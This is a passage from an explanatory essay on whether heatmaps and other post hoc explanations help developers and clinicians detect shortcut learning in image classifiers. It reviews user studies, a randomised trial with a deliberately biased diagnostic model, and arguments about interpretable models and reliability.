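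Heatmaps also raised false alarms. When the researchers gave a clean network dog pictures with a tag, its SmoothGrad heatmaps had a similarity of 0.73 to a map marking only the tag. The similarity was 0.76 for the shortcut network, so a user could hardly have told the networks apart by how brightly the tag showed. This fits what Clark and colleagues found with watermarks on cats and dogs.

Concept activation vectors detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, and were less prone to false alarms, but they detected the blur poorly. When the user tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results for a shortcut network did not differ significantly from those for a clean one. An automatic method that cuts pictures into segments and treats these as candidate concepts isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested.

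The last kind of explanation ranks the training pictures by how much each one influenced the network's output on a test picture. If the test picture had a tag, more of the top-ranked training pictures had one too, so a user who already suspected the tag could confirm it. However, a common way to check these rankings is to measure the share of top-ranked pictures with the same label as the test picture, and this share was higher for shortcut networks. A user who relied on this check could become more confident in a bad network.

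### What users made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean network, not told | Clean network, told | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told |
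|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that had been told about the cues and given concept scores clearly rejected the shortcut network. The researchers conclude that no explanation was effective for people who had not been told about the cues.

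That may be slightly too harsh, because heatmaps and concept scores seem to have created some doubt. Among people who had not been told about the shortcut, those who saw either kind of explanation gave the clean network a 4 and the shortcut network a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. But a neutral rating of 3 would not stop anyone from using the network. Influential training pictures didn't help people distinguish the networks at all.

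### A reply using trained detectors

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. In a toy task with a stripe as the cue, they compared ideal heatmaps, which marked exactly what each network used, with heatmaps of random noise. On the measure in the top row of the similarity table, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965, so even a useless explanation can score close to 1.

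They replaced the human user with a program. For each cue they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart, using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and 50% means the explanations contain nothing the classifier could use.

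The idea comes from information theory. For a perfect classifier,

loss = 1 − *D*,

where *D* measures how much the two sets of explanations differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Trained classifiers are rarely good enough for the formula to hold, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

The table shows the range of scores for three cues (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture) on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes.

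| Explanation | Flat shapes (%) | Three-dimensional shapes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 72–83 | 99–100 |
| Influential training pictures | 80–89 | 68–87 |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74 | 57–72 |

For the three-dimensional shapes, the shortcut could be detected from heatmaps at least 98% of the time, even when the pictures lacked the cue and the label was unrelated to it. But Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person to the shortcut.

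Heatmaps can therefore contain information that people miss, which is consistent with the user study. But this result doesn't show that a developer could find an unknown shortcut this way, because the classifier learned from 70 networks that the researchers knew had the shortcut, and anyone who can build such networks already knows the cue. A harder test would train the classifier on networks that use a stripe and try it on networks that use a square. Success would suggest that shortcuts leave some common trace in heatmaps.

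### False alarms and misplaced confidence

People can misread a heatmap even when they know what the cue is. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes an experiment with two image classifiers, only one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the picture. People saw explanations for pictures with the border and said whether the border had affected the prediction.

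The paper's own method extends layer-wise relevance propagation by following one channel at a time and adding example pictures in which that channel mattered most.

| Explanation | Said "yes" when the classifier used the border (%) | Said "yes" when it did not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1 | 27.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 47.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7 | 50.3 |

The false alarms would matter a lot if shortcuts of this kind were rare. Suppose 10 out of 100 classifiers use the border. With the best method, a reviewer would correctly flag about 9 of the 10 but would also flag about 25 of the other 90, so only about a quarter of the warnings would be right. With Grad-CAM, about 15% would be right.

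People's confidence did not indicate how accurate they were. Those who saw Integrated Gradients heatmaps did little better than guessing but reported the highest confidence, about 77%. They also rated the heatmaps among the clearest, while the most effective method received the lowest ratings for clarity.

It is hard to draw conclusions from studies that only ask people to rate explanations. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether heatmaps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification, but a high trust rating is a good result only if the model is trustworthy.

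*DEXTER* (2025) uses generated pictures and text to describe what a classifier responds to, and found that none of the five most important features for "dog sled" included a sled. That is the kind of clue a developer needs to find a shortcut. But the 100 people in its user study judged only how well the generated pictures matched what the classifier attended to, not whether it had a shortcut.

### Doctors and a biased model

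In a hospital, the user is trying to diagnose a patient and may not be looking for faults in the model. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues examined this situation in a randomised study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

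The clinicians first judged two cases alone, then six with predictions from a model. The predictions for three of those six came from a standard version of the model, and the other three from a version that the researchers had deliberately biased. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, with heatmaps that pointed to irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant these heatmaps to be obvious, with the model completely focused on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease.

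Without any help, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the model's predictions changed this, in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so heatmaps may have slightly reduced accuracy or recovered more than half of the loss, although the results make it unlikely that they prevented most of the harm.

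The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have. Healthcare Dive adds that nearly 67% of participants did not know that models could be systematically biased. Many therefore had no particular reason to treat an odd heatmap as a warning. The study was online, and clinicians might be more careful or more rushed with real patients.

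A smaller experiment, without a planted bias, also found little benefit from heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of published studies, describes the experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with a model's predictions and 88.5% accurate when SmoothGrad heatmaps were added to the predictions. The increase from adding heatmaps was not significant.

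### When explanations are more likely to help

Knowing which cue to look for helps people find a shortcut, but they can sometimes find one without knowing. In the repeat of the wolf experiment, participants had to work out the classifier's rule for themselves. The cue there was snow, which covers a large area and is easy to name, unlike a slight blur or the traces of a particular scanner.

Other experiments on unknown cues have been less encouraging. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) used computer-generated animals made of blocks, whose colour, posture, block shape and background could each be linked to the label. Users saw either concepts found by a program or counterfactuals, which are versions of a picture altered until the model's answer changes. According to Colin and colleagues' summary, neither helped people identify the properties the model used.

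A middle course is to warn people that shortcuts exist and give them a list to check. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) does this with classifiers that base their predictions on separate concepts. People read an explanation of the problem that uses wolves and snow as the example, then mark any concept that seems irrelevant or isn't on the object. This replaces an open-ended search with a series of yes-or-no judgements, but people will still miss any cue that isn't on the list.

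The value of expertise is less clear, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. The people recruited online for the wolf experiment needed no training in machine learning to benefit from heatmaps. The clinicians knew far more about chest X-rays, but a biased model still misled them.

Seeing several pictures probably helps, since people can spot a rule only when the model applies it repeatedly. With Grad-CAM, people correctly predicted 77.6% of the wolf classifier's answers after studying five pictures and 85.7% after ten, but studying fifteen brought no further gain. By contrast, each clinician saw only three cases from a biased model, and was trying to diagnose the patients rather than learn how the model worked.

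The choice of examples matters too. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to pick the better of two text classifiers from explanations of a few documents. People did better when a program chose documents that covered many of the important words than when it chose them at random. They left the equivalent method for pictures to future work. For a sheep classifier, a good selection would include sheep on gravel and fields without sheep, but a developer who knows to include those already suspects that the classifier relies on grass.

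## What a partial explanation can establish about trustworthiness

Suppose a developer who doesn't specifically suspect that a classifier relies on grass studies a hundred of its heatmaps and finds that every one highlights the sheep. Whether this is a reason to trust the classifier depends on how the developer wants to use it.

A model is trustworthy only for some task and some range of conditions. A farmer, for instance, might want a network that finds at least 95% of the sheep photographed by the farm's cameras, in sheds as well as fields and in every season. In symbols, the claim is

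P(network finds the sheep | condition *c*) ≥ 0.95 for every condition *c* in the range.

The same network could meet this standard on summer pasture and fail it in a shed. Trust, by contrast, is the user's attitude, and it can change while the model stays the same. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) point out in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that an explanation can persuade people and still be poor evidence that a prediction is dependable.

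### One counterexample, many clean results

One confirmed exception refutes the claim that a network recognises sheep by the animal in all ordinary photographs. A developer has found an exception if the "sheep" score falls from 0.95 to 0.20 when gravel replaces the grass and the sheep is left untouched. To rule out the editing itself as the cause, the developer can paste in a different patch of grass and check that the score stays high.

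Heatmaps that highlight the animal cannot prove that a network never relies on grass, however many there are, because each covers a single photograph and the network may use grass in others. A heatmap can also miss a cue that the network used. In the worst case, some popular heatmap methods provably do no better than guessing at how small changes to the image affect the output.

Confirming that a network relies on something other than the animal, such as the grass, doesn't make it useless, since a slight reliance may never change a label. A network proven to use only the animal could still be untrustworthy, because it might recognise the animal badly.

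Tests of accuracy have the same asymmetry, but they let a developer quantify the remaining doubt. Suppose a network correctly labels 300 randomly chosen photographs of sheep off grass. If its true error rate were 1%, it would have only about a 5% chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰). The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1% on photographs from that source. A developer can't calculate a similar figure from a hundred heatmaps that show no shortcut unless someone has measured how often heatmaps reveal a shortcut when one exists.

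### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose someone has found that 30% of sheep classifiers have a shortcut, and that an audit based on explanations flags 40% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 classifiers, 300 have a shortcut. The audit flags 120 of them and misses 180. It also flags 70 of the 700 sound classifiers and passes the other 630.

Of the 810 classifiers that pass the audit, 180 have a shortcut, so a pass lowers the probability of a shortcut only from 30% to 22%. Of the 190 that the audit flags, 120 have a shortcut, so a flag raises the probability to 63%. The table shows how these figures change with the quality of the audit.

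| Shortcut classifiers flagged (%) | Sound classifiers flagged (%) | Chance of a shortcut after a clean audit (%) | Chance of a shortcut after a flag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 22.2 | 63.2 |
| 80 | 10 | 8.7 | 77.4 |
| 95 | 10 | 2.3 | 80.3 |
| 40 | 1 | 20.6 | 94.5 |
| 80 | 40 | 12.5 | 46.2 |

If an audit catches more shortcuts, that mainly makes a clean result more reassuring, while fewer false alarms mainly make a flag more convincing. An audit that almost never raises a false alarm but misses most shortcuts gives good grounds for rejecting a classifier it flags, but almost none for approving one it passes.

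Repeating the audit helps only if the repetitions can fail independently. Five independent clean audits of the kind in the top row would lower the probability to about 5%. But if all five use heatmaps and the shortcut is a trace of the camera, they will probably all miss it. If the audit missed the same classifiers and raised the same false alarms every time, the probability would stay at 22% however often the developer ran it.

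These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Researchers can plant shortcuts and count how many an audit finds, but the result applies only to the kinds of shortcut they planted. For example, an audit that finds 95% of hospital tags may find hardly any blurs.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Another option is to avoid models that need auditing in this way. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when the stakes are high, developers should use interpretable models, whose form is restricted so that people can follow what they compute. She thinks post hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be the same model, and nobody would need both. She concludes that if an explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases and users can't tell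 which, they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

An explanation can also predict a model's answers by relying on features the model doesn't use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use. Journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race as well. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. Similarly, someone could predict a sheep classifier's labels fairly well from whether a picture contains a fence, even if the classifier ignored fences.

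Her objection is strong against an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but weaker against a narrow statement such as "the score falls by 0.75 when gravel replaces the grass in this photograph", which can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the network. Unreliable evidence can also be useful. The audit in the top row of the table misses most shortcuts, yet a flag from it doubles the probability that one is present. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, add that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its input.

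For images, Rudin recommends prototype networks. During training, a prototype network selects parts of the training photographs, such as the head of a blue jay, as prototypes. It then labels a new picture using a weighted sum of how closely parts of the picture resemble these prototypes. According to Rudin, prototype networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

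A prototype network trained on sheep in fields could easily learn a patch of grass as a prototype for "sheep". A developer looking through the prototypes would probably notice, which is an advantage over an ordinary ResNet-50. But a prototype that shows a woolly flank is less reassuring than it looks, because the numbers at one position in a deep layer can carry information from the rest of the picture.

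Rudin also believes that an interpretable model would have exposed the hospital cue in the pneumonia X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied. That is likely if the cue was a visible marker. But most other regions of the image were also enough on their own to identify the hospital, and exposure is less likely there because a prototype taken from one of those regions might look like an ordinary piece of lung.

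She expects accurate interpretable models to exist because a limited amount of data usually permits many models that are about equally accurate but give different answers on some inputs. She calls these models a Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably contains a model simple enough to follow. This is plausible, but anyone who chooses from such a set by accuracy may pick a model that relies on the wrong feature. In the earlier example of 2,000 photographs, a rule based on grass was right 95% of the time and one based on shape 90%, so a Rashomon set that allowed a five-point loss in accuracy would contain both. Both rules are simple enough that a person who reads them can reject the one based on grass, despite its higher accuracy.

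Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators could forbid a model that people can't follow if an interpretable model performs equally well, even if the first model comes with a post hoc explanation. For the sheep classifier, the images used to compare the two models would have to include sheep off grass. Otherwise a company could defend an opaque network that relied on grass by showing that it outperformed an interpretable one that relied on shape.

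### Reliability without an explanation

The main argument against demanding explanations comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but trials showed it did not. If a network that nobody can explain makes fewer mistakes than the alternatives, a hospital that rejects it will misdiagnose patients it could have diagnosed correctly.

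Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that hospitals don't have to choose between testing and explanation. Developers should test every medical model thoroughly, whether or not it also needs an explanation. Cinà and colleagues also dispute the comparison with drugs. A network may be more like an X-ray machine, which only specialists may operate because someone has to keep its possible failures under control. Networks can also become less reliable when their inputs change.

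The sheep classifier shows how much depends on the choice of test. Suppose the developer tests it only on the earlier example's photographs with grass, of which 950 show sheep and 50 don't. The classifier answers "sheep" every time and scores 95%. Photographs from a second farm would give a similar result if the sheep there also stood on grass. The developer would approve the classifier, although its answers in this test contain no information about whether a sheep is present. The mistake would lie in testing one range of conditions and drawing a conclusion about another, rather than in testing itself.

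Rich Caruana and colleagues described a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care would have put these patients in danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. A defender of testing can rightly reply that the network accurately predicted deaths under normal care, and that nobody should use it to allocate care without testing it for that purpose. But someone first has to notice that these are different tasks, and in this case the odd result for patients with asthma revealed the difference.

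Hatherley and colleagues take from Krishnan (2020) three problems that doctors may face with a model they can't understand. Doctors may have no justification for accepting its output, no way to detect bias or spurious reasoning, and no rational way to settle a disagreement with it. Hatherley and colleagues accept that information about a model's reliability can help justify a decision without any explanation of how the model works. Test results for each combination of label and background would also help a developer detect a shortcut.

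Disagreements between a classifier and a person are harder to settle with test results alone. Suppose the classifier detects no sheep in a dark photograph of a shed, but the farmer thinks there is one. If we knew only that the classifier was 95% accurate overall, we would have reason to trust it over the farmer. Knowing that it relies on grass would give us reason to trust the farmer instead, because there is probably no grass in the shed.

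### Which situations count as similar

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) develops a general theory, called computational reliabilism, of when people can believe a computer's results without following its steps. Durán and Formanek wrote it with computer simulations in mind. On this theory, a person has good reason to believe a result if it comes from a process that produces true results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A good cup from an unreliable espresso machine is just luck, but a reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, and people can expect this without knowing how the machine works.

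Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- checks that the program is correct and that its results match measurements
- agreement between different models of the same thing
- a record of past successes and failures
- the knowledge of experts, which they consider weak on its own.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to algorithms in general.

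The sheep classifier could pass all four of Durán and Formanek's checks. The program runs correctly, and its labels match the photographs taken in fields. Ten networks trained on the same pictures agree because all ten have learned to use grass. The classifier has worked well all summer, and an expert who reviews its output finds few mistakes. Durán and Formanek can answer that their theory also requires good reasons for relying on the checks themselves. A test set in which nearly every sheep stands on grass would not provide such reasons. But they say they don't know where this chain of checks ends.

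A process that is reliable in one situation will probably be reliable in similar ones, but someone has to decide which situations are similar. A sheep on grass and the same sheep on gravel are very different inputs to a network that relies on grass, though most people would consider them similar. A developer who doesn't know which cues a network uses can't tell whether its good record will continue in new situations, and a partial explanation can identify some of those cues.

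Grote similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that a medical model's opacity matters insofar as it threatens the model's ability to work in new settings or a doctor's ability to make good decisions with it. Koskinen raises a different objection in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, arguing that accounts like Durán and Formanek's deal with opacity but not with questions of agency when scientists depend on machines for what they know.

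### Explaining one decision

Even if explanations help developers, they may not help a doctor treat a particular patient. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients safer or fairer. They recommend rigorous testing instead, on data like the training data and on data from elsewhere, and warn against requiring explanations as a condition of use. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, explanations can be useful for studying a model's overall behaviour, but a user often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense and so relies on intuition.

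Cinà and colleagues largely concede this point for image networks, but think it applies mainly to them. In a health record, a highlighted glucose level has a clear meaning, and a doctor can judge whether it should matter. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, so if a heatmap highlights a kidney, the doctor recognises the kidney but can't know whether the network did.

The sheep classifier's heatmaps would give false reassurance when they look right. If a heatmap highlights the sheep, a viewer will assume that the network has recognised an animal, but it may have responded to the texture of the wool or to evidence that spread from the grass. A heatmap that highlights grass in an empty field is more useful, because the viewer can already see that the label is wrong.

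Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a study in which heatmaps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease in chest X-rays. This is a problem for anyone who uses a heatmap to find disease, but it is weaker evidence about whether heatmaps are faithful to the network. If the network relied on a hospital's marker, a perfectly faithful heatmap would highlight the marker rather than the disease.

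Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they saw heatmaps as well as the model's predictions. They were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In Jabbour and colleagues' study of hospital clinicians, however, heatmaps gave little protection against a deliberately biased model. The tasks and participants differed, so the studies don't contradict each other. A heatmap may help an expert catch a fairly good model's occasional mistakes without revealing that a model is bad.

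*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) reports that people often use post hoc explanations to restore confidence in a model after it has been used on unfamiliar data or has performed worse for some groups of patients than for others. But in those circumstances the model is already more likely than usual to rely on a shortcut, and the audit calculation shows that a reassuring explanation is weak evidence that it doesn't.

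### When explanations agree

One way to get more out of fallible explanations is to compare several. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, set out criteria for doing this. Let *A*(*x*) and *B*(*x*) be the explanations that two methods give for picture *x*, converted to a common form such as a heatmap, and let *d* be the distance between two explanations. The methods should agree about the same picture,

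*d*(*A*(*x*), *B*(*x*)) < *ε*,

and they should give different explanations for sufficiently different pictures,

*d*(*A*(*x*), *B*(*x*′)) > *ε*′.

The developer chooses the limits *ε* and *ε*′ to suit the purpose. Schuster and Boge allow occasional exceptions to the second condition, because two different pictures can have the same explanation.

The second condition guards against treating uninformative agreement between methods as evidence. Suppose two methods both highlight the lower half of a photograph of sheep in a field. If they also highlight the lower half of photographs of a kitchen, a beach and a car park, their agreement is not evidence that the network relies on grass.

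Schuster and Boge also require each method to pass a similar check on its own before anyone compares it with others. It should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. Some popular methods fail this check. Rudin shows two nearly identical heatmaps for one photograph, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". Methods whose heatmaps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network also fail. Different methods often disagree, too. Schuster and Boge cite studies in which LIME and SHAP rarely gave the same explanation.

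Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence if they can make the same mistake. Suppose two audits each flag 40% of classifiers with a shortcut and 10% of the rest, as before. If their errors are independent and both flag a classifier, the probability of a shortcut rises from 30% to 87%. If they always produce the same result, it rises only to 63%, the same as with one audit. LIME and occlusion both hide patches of the image, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between LIME and a test with new photographs.

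Schuster and Boge say that consistent explanations can still be wrong, so they treat their criteria as necessary but not sufficient for trust. They leave it to future experiments to measure how strongly passing the criteria correlates with being correct. Applying the criteria also requires judging which pictures are similar. A photograph of a sheep on grass and an edited copy with gravel in place of the grass differ in most of their pixels but show the same animal. If a network relies on grass, a good explanation should change between the two pictures, so a developer who counted them as similar might reject a method that explained the network correctly.

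### Predictions, interventions and a stated range

A partial explanation is much stronger if it predicts something that could turn out to be false. "The network uses the background" is too vague to test properly. A better explanation would be that in daytime photographs where grass fills at least a third of the picture, the "sheep" score depends mainly on the grass. This predicts that the network will label many empty fields as sheep, that replacing the grass with gravel will cut the score by more than half, and that painting grass over the sheep will change the score much less.

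A successful prediction supports an explanation more strongly if it would have been unlikely to succeed were the explanation wrong. Suppose a developer gives the explanation a 50% chance of being right, and the gravel prediction would succeed 90% of the time if the explanation is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. One success raises the probability that the explanation is right to 82%, and success with a second, independent prediction with the same success rates raises it to 95%. The prediction that an ordinary photograph of a sheep in a field will get the label "sheep" would probably succeed either way. If it would succeed 95% of the time when the explanation is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong, its success raises the probability only from 50% to 51%.

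The gravel test is also an intervention, so it avoids a problem with ordinary photographs, where fences and grass occur together and either could seem to explain the labels. Removing the fence and keeping the grass, then doing the reverse, shows which of them changes the score. A developer who has found a direction for grass inside the network can check the result by suppressing that direction.

An explanation needs testing within its stated range of inputs, and nobody should rely on it outside that range. An explanation that covers daytime photographs doesn't cover infrared pictures taken at night, where the network may use something else. Researchers have proved guarantees that cover every possible input for very small models, but the short proofs guaranteed much less accuracy than the models achieved. For an image network, good evidence over a narrow range is a more realistic aim.

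### Tests on counterexamples and monitoring

An explanation that passes such tests shows which groups of photographs the developer needs for measuring worst-group accuracy, but not how often the network will fail in use. Cinà and colleagues suggest that developers could also use explanations to discard a medically implausible model before testing it on patients.

Explanations can also guide checks after release. Suppose 1 in 50 of a farm's sheep photographs shows the animal off grass, and the classifier misses only these, so it still finds 98% of the sheep. If the farmer checks 100 random sheep photographs a week, about two will show sheep off grass, and in roughly one week out of eight none will. A farmer who knows about the grass can instead check photographs from the yard and the sheds, and will find the problem almost at once.

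Random checks are still necessary because they can catch failures nobody has thought of, such as errors that begin after the farmer replaces a camera. Cinà and colleagues say clinicians could help in a similar way in hospitals by reporting predictions whose explanations look wrong, so that someone can investigate whether the same fault affects other predictions.

Monitoring also has to cover the conditions of use, which can change while the network stays the same. If the farmer moves half the flock into sheds in November, the share of sheep that the classifier misses will rise from 2% to about 50%.
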